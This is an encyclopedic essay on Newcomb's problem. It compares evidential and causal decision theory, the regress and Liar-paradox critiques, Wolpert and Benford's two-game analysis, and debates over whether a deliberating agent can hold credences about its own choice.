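# Choosing while believing one is predicted: self-prediction and the payoff matrix in Newcomb's problem

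## Newcomb's problem and the belief that one has been predicted

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and keeps whatever is inside. Earlier, a being or device called the Predictor examined the agent and forecast its choice. The Predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this and knows that the Predictor is nearly always right, but does not know which forecast the Predictor made.

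The physicist William Newcomb came up with the problem in 1960 but never published it. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party. Nozick published it in 1969 in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Nearly everyone he tried it on found the answer obvious, but they split almost evenly over what it was. Newcomb said he would take just the one box, according to *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010) by Wolpert and Benford, the latter of whom had worked with him. Nozick favoured taking both.

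Several conditions usually go unstated, and Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, writes them out. The Predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. It fills the boxes first, and the agent then has ample time to think; if the deliberation came before the filling, it could influence the forecast and the problem would lose its point. The agent cares only about the money and plays only once, so it has no reputation to build. The payoff matrix, the table of its winnings for each pair of choice and prediction, is then:

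| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### Two ways to read the table

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one in each column of the payoff matrix. If the million is there, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. If it is not, two-boxing pays $1,000 rather than nothing. This is an argument from dominance, the principle that an agent should choose an option that pays more in every state, provided the choice does not affect the state.

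The proviso matters, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. He overlooks that studying raises his chance of passing. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008) shows how much depends on the choice of columns in Newcomb's problem as well. If the columns are "Predictor correct" and "Predictor mistaken", one-boxing pays $1,000,000 or $0 and two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000. The four payoffs are the same as before, but neither row now dominates, and an agent that gives the "correct" column a probability of 0.9 will want to take one box.

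Evidential decision theory is the rule to choose the act with the highest expected payoff conditional on doing it. Write r for the Predictor's reliability, the probability that the prediction is correct given the choice actually made, and suppose for simplicity that it is the same for both choices. Then the expected payoffs in dollars are:

- one-boxing: 1,000,000r
- two-boxing: 1,000,000(1 − r) + 1,000

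One-boxing is worth more than two-boxing when 2,000,000r exceeds 1,001,000, that is, when r exceeds 0.5005. At r = 0.99, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000; at r = 0.9, they are worth $900,000 and $101,000. The Predictor need only be slightly more accurate than a coin toss because the opaque box can hold a thousand times as much as the transparent one. If it could hold only ten times as much, the threshold would be 0.55. Nozick presumed that at r = 0.6 everyone would take both boxes, although one-boxing is then worth $600,000 and two-boxing $401,000. Neal guesses that Nozick was wrong and that many people would still take only the opaque box.

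Causal decision theory is the rule to choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed what the act cannot cause. In the version that David Lewis published in 1981, the agent spreads its credence (its degree of belief, expressed as a probability) over hypotheses about how things depend causally on its acts, and averages each act's payoff over those hypotheses. Here there are two of them: the million is in the box whatever the agent does, or it is missing whatever the agent does. Write q for the agent's box-credence, its credence that the Predictor forecast one-boxing and so put the million in. The expected payoffs become:

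- one-boxing: 1,000,000q
- two-boxing: 1,000,000q + 1,000

The same q appears in both lines because neither act can change what is in the box. Two-boxing yields $1,000 more for every value of q, so the agent does not need to work out q.

The two theories disagree about whether good news that an act does not cause should count in its favor. Schmidtz and Wright retell a case of Nozick's in which Joe does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died of a heritable disease that is genetically linked to an academic bent. Joe would like to be an academic, but choosing athletics would be evidence that he is the other man's son. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on that basis, since nothing Joe does now can change who his father is. Two-boxers hold that taking one box likewise cannot change whether the million is there. One-boxers point out that people who take one box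 leave richer, and causal decision theorists reply that Newcomb's problem is an odd case that rewards irrationality. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, argue that the causal dominance principle is false and defend two-boxing on other grounds.

The evidential pair of formulas uses r and the causal pair uses q. Neither pair contains a probability that the agent will one-box, so it seems that an agent could calculate either one without any opinion about what it will do.

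### Three beliefs in one distribution

The agent in Newcomb's problem has to believe that both options are open, that the prediction is already fixed, and that the prediction very probably matches whatever the agent is about to choose. This last belief is a meta-belief, a belief about one's own beliefs or deliberation, because the Predictor forecast the outcome of the same deliberation in which the agent is now using that belief.

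As bare probabilities these beliefs are consistent. Write p for the act-credence, the agent's credence while deliberating that it will one-box. Take an agent with p = 0.5 and a Predictor with r = 0.99, and multiply:

| | Forecast one-boxing | Forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | pr = 0.495 | p(1 − r) = 0.005 |
| Agent two-boxes | (1 − p)(1 − r) = 0.005 | (1 − p)r = 0.495 |

The agent gives a probability of 0.5 to each choice, 0.5 to each forecast, and 0.99 to the choice and forecast agreeing. These probabilities are consistent, and the cells add up to 1.

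This result is modest, though, because the table does not show that the forecast is past or that the choice is up to the agent. Wolpert and Benford base their diagnosis on this gap. They note that the table can be factored either as the probability of the choice times the probability of the forecast given the choice, or as the probability of the forecast times the probability of the choice given the forecast. On their account, the one-boxer takes the Predictor's accuracy as given and sets the probability of the choice. The two-boxer takes the probability of the forecast as given and sets a probability of choosing that is the same whichever forecast the Predictor made. An agent cannot in general do both. In the table above, the probability of one-boxing is 0.99 if the Predictor forecast one-boxing and 0.01 if it forecast two-boxing, and the two probabilities differ whenever r is above one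 half and the choice is uncertain. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the two camps are playing different games.

Neal answers that the game two-boxers are supposedly playing leaves out the problem's defining feature, the Predictor's skill. A forecast can be correlated with a choice without being caused by it, and causal decision theory requires only that the choice not cause the forecast. He seems to be right, since the causal formulas use q, and q can come from the same table as r.

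### How trust in the Predictor ties the box to the choice

The million is in the box in two of the four cells: where the agent one-boxes and the Predictor foresaw it, and where the agent two-boxes and the Predictor erred. Adding them gives

q = pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)

With r = 0.99 this simplifies to q = 0.01 + 0.98p. Feeding the result into the causal formulas gives:

| Act-credence p | Box-credence q | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
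|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.108 | $108,000 | $109,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.7 | 0.696 | $696,000 | $697,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.892 | $892,000 | $893,000 |

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one at every value of p, so an agent that reasons from dominance can ignore p when choosing. But p still affects how much the agent can expect to win, and it may affect the choice itself in problems where no act dominates.

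The identity can also be solved for p. Unless r is exactly one half, p = (q − (1 − r)) / (2r − 1), so an agent that trusts the Predictor and has a credence about the box is committed to a credence about its own choice. With r = 0.99, if it thinks there is a 0.696 chance that the million is there, consistency commits it to a 0.7 chance of one-boxing, even if it has never considered that question. Some credences about the box are ruled out, because a 0.995 chance that the million is there would require a probability of one-boxing greater than 1.

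All this requires r to be the right kind of reliability. Schmidtz and Wright cite Isaac Levi's 1975 point that the probability of the forecast given the choice differs from the probability of the choice given the forecast. The overall success rate differs from both. If 99 people in 100 take both boxes, a Predictor that forecasts two-boxing for everyone is right 99 percent of the time, but every one-boxer gets nothing.

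The agent must also hold r as its own credence, and r must not change as p changes. A track record gives only an outside observer's frequencies. Neal therefore makes it a condition of the problem that nothing the agent knows, including how its deliberation is going, should alter its probability that the forecast is correct given the choice. He shows how this condition can fail with an example in which players randomize. Half of them resolve to one-box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, and the Predictor can tell the two groups apart but cannot foresee the outcome of the randomizing. It forecasts each player's likelier act, so it is correct for 80 percent of the one-boxers and 80 percent of the two-boxers. But a player who has settled on 0.8 can work out that the forecast was one-boxing, and that it is therefore certainly right if the randomizing selects one box and certainly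 wrong if it selects both. Nozick closed this loophole by stipulating that the Predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to randomize.

When p = 0 or p = 1, the usual definition of conditional probability fails for the choice the agent is certain not to make. The definition divides the probability that two things both happen by the probability of the condition, so for an agent certain to one-box, the probability of the forecast given two-boxing is zero divided by zero. Wolpert and Benford adopt the convention that a choice with zero probability contributes nothing to the joint distribution. The identity then still holds (at p = 1 it gives q = r), but the evidential formula for two-boxing still lacks a value for this conditional probability, which bears on whether the set-up is coherent. Setting r = 1 raises the separate question of whether a perfect Predictor leaves the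 agent anything to choose.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes a related worry about the evidential rule itself as a "touch of circularity". The agent chooses an act by consulting an expectation conditional on that act, as if the act were already settled. Sjölander answers that the agent consults its own model of the world, which exists before the act and helps to cause it. The facts may later turn out to agree with the model. This puts the steps in a sensible order in time, but it leaves open what the model should include about the act the agent has yet to choose.

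### Being predicted, knowing the prediction, forecasting oneself

Believing that one has been predicted means having a high r. This belief links p and q but doesn't determine the value of either. An agent with r = 0.99 may think it will almost certainly one-box, think it will almost certainly two-box, or have no idea which it will do.

Knowing what the Predictor forecast is much stronger, because it puts q at 0 or 1. The agent in the standard problem lacks this knowledge, but some stories supply it without making this obvious. Neal discusses one, by Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and her classmates scoff at anyone who takes one box. From this she can infer, before deciding, that the oracle left the opaque box empty, just as if she could see inside it. Given what she knows, one-boxing pays nothing and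 two-boxing pays $1,000. By Neal's account, advocates of both theories widely agree that an agent who can see into the box should take both boxes. Schmidtz and Wright would take one box if they knew only that one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers roughly $100,000, but they too would take both if the opaque box became transparent.

An agent forecasts its own choice when it has a value for p, and it can do this without a Predictor. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek starts with a diner who will choose between red and white wine tonight and may already have a probability for each. Even when there is a Predictor, an agent can be confident about its own choice without knowing what the Predictor forecast. If r = 0.99, an agent certain that it will one-box should still allow a 1 percent chance that the box is empty.

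An agent can therefore trust the Predictor without knowing the forecast. Whether it can trust the Predictor without forecasting itself is harder to say, since any definite credence about the box brings an act-credence along with it. Can an agent that is still making up its mind have a credence about what it will do, and can it then still work out which choice pays best? The literature contains five main views:

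- The agent's situation cannot be coherently described; J. L. Mackie wrote in 1977 that no conceivable situation fits the whole of the intended specification.
- A deliberating agent has no usable probability for its own choice, a claim that Liu and Price trace to Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi and illustrate with someone who thinks it 70 percent probable that she will do a thing while she is still choosing whether to do it.
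- Whatever the agent believes about its own choosing, it may not use that belief as a reason for the choice.
- Deciding is itself a way of knowing what one will do, so that deliberating agents, according to Joyce, in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, are free to believe what they want about their own actions.
- The agent's forecast of itself is evidence like any other, and belongs in the calculation.

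## The view that the agent's situation cannot be coherently described

Some philosophers think that Newcomb's problem has no right answer because nobody could be in the agent's situation. Mackie argued that any explanation of the Predictor's reliability would make the problem's structure incoherent. Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, place the fault earlier, in the attempt to say what the agent believes.

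### A description that never ends

In the circumstances that Maitzen and Wilson call C1, an agent sees the two boxes but has no idea that their contents depend on a prediction. The agent should obviously take both boxes, because $1,000 is in plain view and there is no reason to leave it behind. Newcomb's problem is not supposed to have an obvious answer, so C1 leaves something out. The agent must also believe that the Predictor has predicted how many boxes it will take, and adding this belief to C1 gives C2.

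Maitzen and Wilson then ask in which circumstances the agent will take the predicted number of boxes. C1 won't do, for the reason just given. They must be circumstances in which the agent believes that the Predictor has predicted how many boxes it will take. But this longer description also ends with "how many boxes it will take", so the same question comes up again and gets the same answer. In their view, replying "in these very circumstances" does not help, because the description was supposed to tell us which circumstances these are.

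One could stop the regress by replacing "how many boxes it will take" with a number. If the number is two, the agent believes that the Predictor forecast two-boxing (C3), infers that the opaque box is empty, and takes both boxes. Two-boxing is again trivially right. So either the description ends and the problem is trivial, or it goes on forever and no finite mind can understand it. Maitzen and Wilson conclude that nobody understands Newcomb's problem, however reliable the Predictor is and however much money is in the boxes.

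Maitzen and Wilson find a similar regress in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Maitzen and Wilson assume that a rational player cooperates only if she believes that her opponent will. Player A's payoff then depends on whether B believes that A believes that B believes, and so on. The essay *Timeless Decision Theory* describes much the same regress and ends it by appealing to symmetry. Players who expect each other to reason the same way about a symmetrical problem can expect to reach the same conclusion, and mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. The essay leaves open what to do when many agents face asymmetrical choices.

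An anonymous referee objected that game theory contains many such circles. Player A is rational if A does best on the assumption that B is rational, and the definition of B's rationality refers back to A. Maitzen and Wilson reply that nobody could learn from this definition what "rational" means. A second objection is that people seem to understand the idea of an omniscient God despite its regress, in which God foreknows what believers do given their belief in his foreknowledge, and so on. Maitzen and Wilson reply that they do not claim to understand this idea themselves.

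That answer is harder to give for ordinary predictions. A voter who reads a published election forecast knows that it is a forecast of how people will vote after reading it, and that the pollster knew this too. It would be strange to conclude that she doesn't understand the forecast.

Maitzen and Wilson also leave out the ordinary reading when they offer a choice between an endless description and a trivial one. "How many boxes it will take" can refer to whatever number the agent ends up taking in its present situation, even if the agent doesn't know that number. Similarly, a guest can believe that the host has written down how many guests will come tonight without knowing what number the host wrote.

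### Finite descriptions that refer to themselves

To make this reply precise, let S stand for the physical set-up, with its boxes, money, Predictor and forecast. Define N as the circumstances in which S holds and the agent believes that N holds. This definition takes one line, although unfolding it gives an endless list: S holds, the agent believes that S holds, the agent believes that it believes that S holds, and so on. Contracts contain similar self-referring clauses, such as one that lets the parties amend "this agreement, including this clause" only in writing. Neal's list of the conditions for a Newcomb problem also refers to itself, since one condition is that participants believe they know everything about the set-up as he states it.

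A one-line definition that refers to itself may still describe nothing, so the reply needs examples of such definitions that work. These examples depend on fixed points. In mathematics, a fixed point is a value that a procedure returns unchanged. A belief or prediction is a fixed point if it remains correct once everyone has reacted to it.

Common knowledge is the standard case. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Two people who look at each other across a table with a coin lying heads up between them have common knowledge that it shows heads, and neither has to run through an infinite list. Game theorists can define their situation as a fixed point C, the broadest situation in which both people know that the coin shows heads and that C holds. Every item on the infinite list follows from this definition.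 If there are finitely many possible situations, game theorists can find C by listing those in which the coin shows heads, then repeatedly removing any in which at least one of the two people cannot rule out a situation that is not on the list. This procedure must end because the list is finite, and the situations that remain make up C.

The same can be done for Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent assigns probabilities of 0.495, 0.005, 0.005 and 0.495 to the four combinations of choice and forecast, whichever combination is actual. In all four, the Predictor has made a forecast and the agent is 99 percent confident that it matches the choice. Because the agent has this confidence in all four, it is certain that it does, certain that it is certain, and so on. The agent therefore has every belief in Maitzen and Wilson's regress, and the four probabilities are enough to describe them all.

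The second case comes from computing. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in his 1938 recursion theorem that for any computation one might carry out on a program's text, there is a program that carries it out on its own text. One way to build such a program is to store a string that holds the rest of the code, with a gap where the string itself belongs. When the program needs its full text, it copies the string and writes the original, in quotation marks, into the copy's gap. The stored string has a gap where one would expect another copy, so the copies do not nest endlessly. An agent that is a program can therefore reason about a Predictor that has read the agent's entire text, and that text can still be short.

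Maitzen and Wilson could repeat what they told the referee, that a definition of N which mentions N is no help to someone who does not already know what N is. This has little force against the model with four combinations, which never mentions N. They could also argue that the difficulty lies in calculating in the situation rather than in describing it. Kleene's theorem gives a program access to its own text but does not guarantee that the program can compute what the text will produce, and a program that attempts this by running itself from the beginning never finishes.

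Their best answer is probably one they hint at in a note. They observe that common knowledge also generates a regress, but they do not claim that this regress makes every version of the Prisoner's Dilemma incomprehensible. They write that the harmful regress comes from supposing that a rational player might cooperate. In Newcomb's problem, it would come from supposing that a rational agent might one-box. The model with four combinations supposes this, since it gives one-boxing a probability of 0.5.

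### The regress of zero probabilities

Maitzen and Wilson press this point in reply to a different objection, that Newcomb's problem does not need a prediction at all. The agent need only accept that the million is likely to be there if it takes one box and unlikely to be there if it takes both, while its choice has no effect on the contents. They doubt that anyone would hold these beliefs together without the story of the Predictor to motivate them. But even if someone did, they argue, a second regress would follow:

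1. The probability of the million given one-boxing has a value only if the agent's act-credence p is above zero.
2. Unless the agent accepts that the million is likely given one-boxing, it has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. A rational agent sees this and sets p at zero.
3. The agent can accept that the million is likely given one-boxing only if it regards that conditional probability as defined, and so only if p is above zero.
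4. By the second step, p is above zero only if the agent already accepts that the million is likely given one-boxing, and the argument starts over.

Maitzen and Wilson also find the regress in medical versions of the problem. In one, a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to go on smoking, and the question is whether a smoker has reason to quit just to avoid evidence of the gene. Terence Horgan thought that quitting would be rational only if the smoker believed that the gene affects what people choose "when confronted with the present decision problem". Maitzen and Wilson ask which problem that is, since the smoker's belief about the gene is part of it.

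The four steps establish that accepting the conditional probability and having a positive p each require the other. An agent with p = 0.5 that trusts the Predictor's record meets both requirements, and so does an agent with p = 0 that accepts no conditional probability for one-boxing. The argument shows that an agent cannot get from the second state to the first by reasoning alone, but not that the first state is incoherent.

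The argument also assumes that the agent is certain it will act rationally. An agent that has some doubt about this, or about which decision theory is correct, will keep p above zero, and some programs avoid zero probabilities by occasionally acting at random. Alternatively, one can give up the usual definition of conditional probability, on which the first step relies. Some probability theorists treat conditional probability as basic and allow it to have a value even when the condition has probability zero. An agent certain that it will two-box can then still believe that, if it one-boxes, the Predictor very probably forecast one-boxing.

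Causal decision theorists can ignore the problem, because their formulas contain no probability conditional on one-boxing. If p = 0 and the Predictor forecasts two-boxers correctly 99 percent of the time, the agent's box-credence q is 0.01. One-boxing is then worth $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000, both well-defined values. The regress of zero probabilities is at most a difficulty for the evidential calculation, and only when the agent is certain what it will do.

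### The Liar and Descartes' demon

Maitzen and Wilson compare Newcomb's problem with the Liar paradox, which arises from the sentence "This sentence is false". If the sentence is true then it is false, and if it is false then it is true. Some philosophers respond that the sentence has no meaning, although every word in it does, and Maitzen and Wilson think that Newcomb's problem likewise only looks comprehensible. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, takes the opposite lesson from the Liar. On his view it makes trouble because we understand it perfectly well; a meaningless sentence could not appear to be both true and false. He sees the regress as a symptom of a circle that is quite intelligible, and regards Newcomb's problem as a paradox of the same family. (The Liar is also the starting point for Gaifman (1999), in *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*,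 who draws from it a principle about rational choice.)

Slezak (1998), in *Rational Decision Theory*, names two ingredients of such paradoxes: self-reference and negation. "This sentence is true" refers to itself but is harmless, because it contains no negation. The self-reference can also be indirect. If one sentence reads "The next sentence is true" and the next reads "The previous sentence is false", neither is paradoxical alone, but the pair is. Slezak thinks the Predictor stands between the agent and itself in the same way, so that an agent trying to anticipate the Predictor is really trying to anticipate its own choice. His later paper puts the argument as a pair of statements about the Predictor, whom he calls the demon:

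- I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts.
- The demon predicts whatever I choose.

If an agent chooses the opposite of what was predicted, and the prediction always matches the choice, then the agent chooses the opposite of whatever it chooses. This has the same form as the Liar paradox.

The word "demon" alludes to Descartes, who imagined that a demon deceived him about everything and looked for something he could still be certain of. Slezak represents Descartes' discovery with a sentence x that reads "I doubt x". To doubt x is to consider that it may be false. But if x is false then I do not doubt it, so the attempt to doubt x leads to certainty. Slezak suggests that the demon that thwarts our beliefs in Descartes is the same one that thwarts our choices in Newcomb's problem. He also describes Newcomb's problem as a Prisoner's Dilemma played against oneself. He cites Richard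 Jeffrey, who in 2004 stopped regarding it as a genuine decision problem and compared it to Escher's staircase, on which one keeps climbing and ends up back at the start.

The weak point is the first of Slezak's two statements, since nothing in Newcomb's problem requires the agent to choose the opposite of the forecast. Slezak's 1998 paper contains a variant that does reward this. There are two boxes, X and Y, and the Predictor puts a million dollars in whichever one it expects the agent not to take. The best replies to each forecast in the two problems are:

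| | Newcomb's problem | Slezak's variant |
|---|---|---|
| First forecast | one-boxing: best reply is two-boxing | X: best reply is Y |
| Second forecast | two-boxing: best reply is two-boxing | Y: best reply is X |

In the variant, the best reply to each forecast makes that forecast wrong, just as each truth value of the Liar sentence implies the other. Slezak thinks that this shows the logic of the original problem. But in the original, two-boxing is the best reply to both forecasts, so a forecast of two-boxing is a fixed point, meaning that an agent who learned of it would still take both boxes. Slezak describes two-boxing as a futile attempt to get an extra $1,000 by outsmarting the Predictor. That seems wrong, because a two-boxer can fully expect the Predictor to have foreseen her choice and left her only $1,000.

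Even the variant has a consistent solution once credences replace certainties. Suppose the Predictor is 99 percent reliable and the agent's credence that it will take X is 0.9. Its credence that the Predictor forecast X is then 0.892, so Y is worth $892,000 to it and X only $108,000. If its credence that it will take X is 0.1, the values are reversed. At 0.5, each box is worth $500,000 and the agent is indifferent. The original problem has no such reversal. If it resembles any of Slezak's sentences, it is "This sentence is true", which we can consistently call true or false. An agent who trusts the Predictor can consistently have an act-credence of 0.1 or 0.9, and its trust does not determine which.

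Slezak also argues against attempts to explain how the Predictor succeeds. Simon Burgess, following a common-cause scheme from Ellery Eells, proposed in 2004 that an earlier brain state causes both the choice and the forecast. Slezak replies that the only brain state that matters is the one at the moment of decision, which comes too late to cause the forecast, and that any earlier state leaves room for a change of mind. He concludes that we should accept the link between choice and forecast as inexplicable and study the logic of the puzzle. But 99 percent reliability leaves some room for changes of mind, and an earlier state can be good evidence of a later decision without being identical to it. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) hold in *The philosopher's paradox* that a decision, like a golf swing, is an extended process, and that its coherence with the agent's other psychological states connects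 it to the forecast through a common cause. Neal thinks this conflicts with the ordinary idea that people can reconsider a view and come to a quite different one, but he accepts that a Predictor could do well enough by exploiting statistical patterns in what people choose.

Slezak's laboratory proposal fits badly with his diagnosis. Scalp electrodes can detect brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a subject is conscious of deciding, and a computer could use this signal to fill the box. Slezak claims that the subject would then face exactly the same choice problem. If so, the situation is not logically impossible. Neal, commenting on a later version of the proposal, considers it ridiculous to allow less than half a second between prediction and choice. He has a point, since the agent in Newcomb's problem is supposed to deliberate after the Predictor has filled the boxes.

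### Two games with different distributions

Wolpert and Benford's two games, which are also the subject of their *The lesson of Newcomb's paradox* (2013), are each coherent when taken alone, and the fault lies in running them together. In the one-boxer's game, the joint distribution is

P(choice, forecast) = P(choice) × P(forecast given choice).

The agent sets the first factor and the Predictor sets the second. In the two-boxer's game it is

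P(choice, forecast) = P(choice) × P(forecast).

The agent again sets the first factor, but the Predictor now sets only the overall probability of each forecast. Here p is a probability that the agent picks, as if it could choose how to weight a coin. With p = 0.5, r = 0.99 and q = 0.5, the two distributions are:

| Choice and forecast | One-boxer's game | Two-boxer's game |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxes, forecast one-boxing | pr = 0.495 | pq = 0.25 |
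| One-boxes, forecast two-boxing | p(1 − r) = 0.005 | p(1 − q) = 0.25 |
| Two-boxes, forecast one-boxing | (1 − p)(1 − r) = 0.005 | (1 − p)q = 0.25 |
| Two-boxes, forecast two-boxing | (1 − p)r = 0.495 | (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.25 |

Multiplying each row's probability by its payoff and adding the results gives the agent's expected winnings. In the one-boxer's game these are 11,000 + 979,000p dollars, which is highest when p = 1. In the two-boxer's game they are 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p) dollars, which is highest when p = 0. An agent who maximizes expected winnings therefore one-boxes in the first game and two-boxes in the second.

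Wolpert and Benford then prove that no single game can combine the two. Suppose the Predictor has fixed its reliability at r, and the agent, whose overall probability of one-boxing is p, wants to be equally likely to two-box whichever forecast the Predictor made. The odds of two-boxing against one-boxing are (1 − p)r to p(1 − r) when the forecast was two-boxing, and (1 − p)(1 − r) to pr when it was one-boxing. If p is neither 0 nor 1, these odds are equal only when r² = (1 − r)², which means r is one half. With r = 0.99 and a 3/4 chance of two-boxing, the odds are 297 to 1 after a forecast of two-boxing and 1 to 33 after a forecast of one-boxing. Wolpert and Benford call such a game "over-played", meaning that the players' strategies taken together violate the laws of probability. Because the conflict arises at any reliability above one half, they think debates about perfect prediction are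 irrelevant. On their view, Newcomb's question is "not properly posed" until someone specifies which game the agent is in.

The proof is correct, but it counts against two-boxers only if they are playing the second game. The table supports Neal's reply that this game discards the Predictor's skill. In the second game, the forecast is correct with probability q for those who take one box and 1 − q for those who take both. These probabilities add up to 1, so the Predictor cannot be right more than half the time for both groups. Anyone playing this game has stopped believing in the Predictor's skill, but two-boxers still believe in it.

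Wolpert and Benford reason that two variables allow only two ways to factor the distribution. Adding a third variable, the agent's disposition, makes it possible to represent what two-boxers believe. Suppose that half of all agents are disposed to one-box and half to two-box, that each acts on its disposition 99 percent of the time, and that the Predictor detects the disposition without error. This produces exactly the numbers in the one-boxer's column, yet the choice has no influence on the prediction. The agent must not know its own disposition, because it would then know what is in the box. A causal decision theorist can calculate with this model, and she will take both boxes.

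Wolpert and Benford would probably object to bringing in causes. They count it as an advantage that their analysis uses only probability theory and expected payoff, and no controversial notion such as causality. They also point out that it has no time variable, so it stays the same if the Predictor makes its "prediction" after the choice, or even by watching the agent choose. A two-boxer would think this difference decisive. If the Predictor filled the opaque box only after observing the choice, taking one box would cause the million to be there, and causal decision theory would recommend one-boxing. The two-boxer's argument rests on the choice having no effect on what is in the box, and an analysis that treats the two cases alike leaves this out.

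## The view that a deliberating agent has no probability for its own choice

Wolpert and Benford treat p as a number the agent picks. Other decision theorists object that an agent deliberating about an act cannot rationally, or cannot usefully, have an act-credence for it (the crowding-out thesis). If they are right, the agent in Newcomb's problem has no value for p. It then has no value for its box-credence q either, because an agent that trusts the Predictor can work out p from q.

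### What the thesis rules out

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, states the thesis as a rule for modeling decisions. A model must not contain the decision maker's probabilities for her own acts, apart from trivial ones such as the probability of an act given that same act. An act here is anything the model represents as completely under her control. Going from one place to another is an act if the model leaves out everything that might stop her. If the model includes each step of the journey, she can have a probability of arriving, but arriving is then no longer an act. Hájek reads Itzhak Gilboa as also holding the thesis as a rule about models. Gaifman derives the thesis from his principle about self-reference.

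The fullest defence is Isaac Levi's, in *Hard Choices* (1986), *The Covenant of Reason* (1997) and a later reply to a critic. The critic was Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), who distinguished two versions:

- The weak thesis: an agent that is choosing does not give any of its options a probability of 0 or 1.
- The strong thesis: an agent that is choosing does not give its options any probabilities at all.

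An agent with p = 0.7 satisfies the weak thesis and violates the strong one. In his reply, *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) accepts the strong thesis but rewords the weak one. He requires only that the agent regard each option as a serious possibility, which he thinks is compatible with giving it zero probability. For example, there is zero probability that the share of heads in an endless series of fair coin tosses will fail to approach one half, yet we need not rule this out.

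Having an act-credence might be incoherent or merely useless. Levi complains that Rabinowicz attributes the first charge to him and Spohn when they make only the second. He holds that an agent can coherently have credences about what it will do, but that they are a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. He derives an inconsistency only by also assuming that principles of rational choice sometimes exclude an available option. His complaint is partly fair, but he also thinks that any theory of choice worth having needs this assumption, so critics understandably take him to be making the stronger charge.

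### Bets on one's own act

Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, point out that decision theorists have long identified credences with betting rates. Suppose someone is equally willing to buy or sell, at a price of $90, a bet that pays $200 if it rains. Her betting rate for rain is 90/200, or 0.45, which is supposed to be her credence that it will rain.

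Spohn argues that this method breaks down when people bet on their own acts. Take a causal decision theorist for whom two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever the opaque box holds. After the Predictor has filled the boxes, a bookmaker offers her one of two bets that she will take only the opaque box:

| Price of the bet | Pays if she one-boxes | Betting rate | Net gain if she wins | Her best plan |
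|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $4,000 | 0.5 | $2,000 | Bet and take one box |
| $200 | $400 | 0.5 | $200 | Refuse and take both boxes |

The two bets have the same odds, but only the first pays enough to make up for the $1,000 she gives up by not taking the transparent box. Her willingness to bet depends on the net gain rather than the odds, so she has no betting rate for one-boxing. If credences are betting rates, she therefore has no credence about which choice she will make.

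Rabinowicz, whose reconstruction this example follows, replies that she should buy the first bet only if she is sure that she will then take one box. Her control over the act does not make her sure, because it guarantees only that she will take one box if she decides to, and she can bet on an act without deciding to do it. She could be sure if she were certain of her own rationality, but if she could also work out which act is rational, she would then be certain what she will do. This contradicts the weak thesis, which says that a deliberating agent is never certain what she will do, and Spohn surely did not mean to give up the weak thesis to prove the strong one.

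The argument still works if she merely thinks it likely that she would one-box after buying the bet. The offer then raises the probability that she will one-box, so her response cannot measure what that probability was before. Rabinowicz objects that this proves too much, because it applies equally to acts well in the future. A large enough bet today on what someone will do next month also changes what she is likely to do then. Yet Levi allows people to have credences about their own later choices, just as they do about other people's.

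Spohn considers the remark "It's very unlikely that I shall wear my shorts outdoors next winter." In his view, the speaker means that she will probably not face a situation in which wearing shorts would be best, such as an unusually warm day or an offer of 1,000 marks to wear them. She isn't giving a probability for the act itself. Once she has to decide whether to put them on, the remark is out of place.

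A defender of credences about future acts can imagine a bet that the agent forgets as soon as she makes it. The forgotten bet gives her no new motive when she later acts, so it can measure her credence about that act. It can't measure her credence about an act she is choosing while betting, because she has no time to forget the bet. Rabinowicz discusses this repair and notes that it turns two simultaneous decisions into a single decision about both the act and the bet, which is how Levi treats them.

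Hájek thinks the mistake is to identify credences with betting rates. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars for falling asleep, he would be much less confident, because he would lie awake worrying. Nobody would infer from this that he has no credence about falling asleep when there is no bet. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, make the general point that the belief that guides betting reflects how the bet might affect the outcome, so it can differ from the agent's credence in the outcome itself.

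These replies seem to me decisive only against those who think that a credence can be something other than a disposition to bet.

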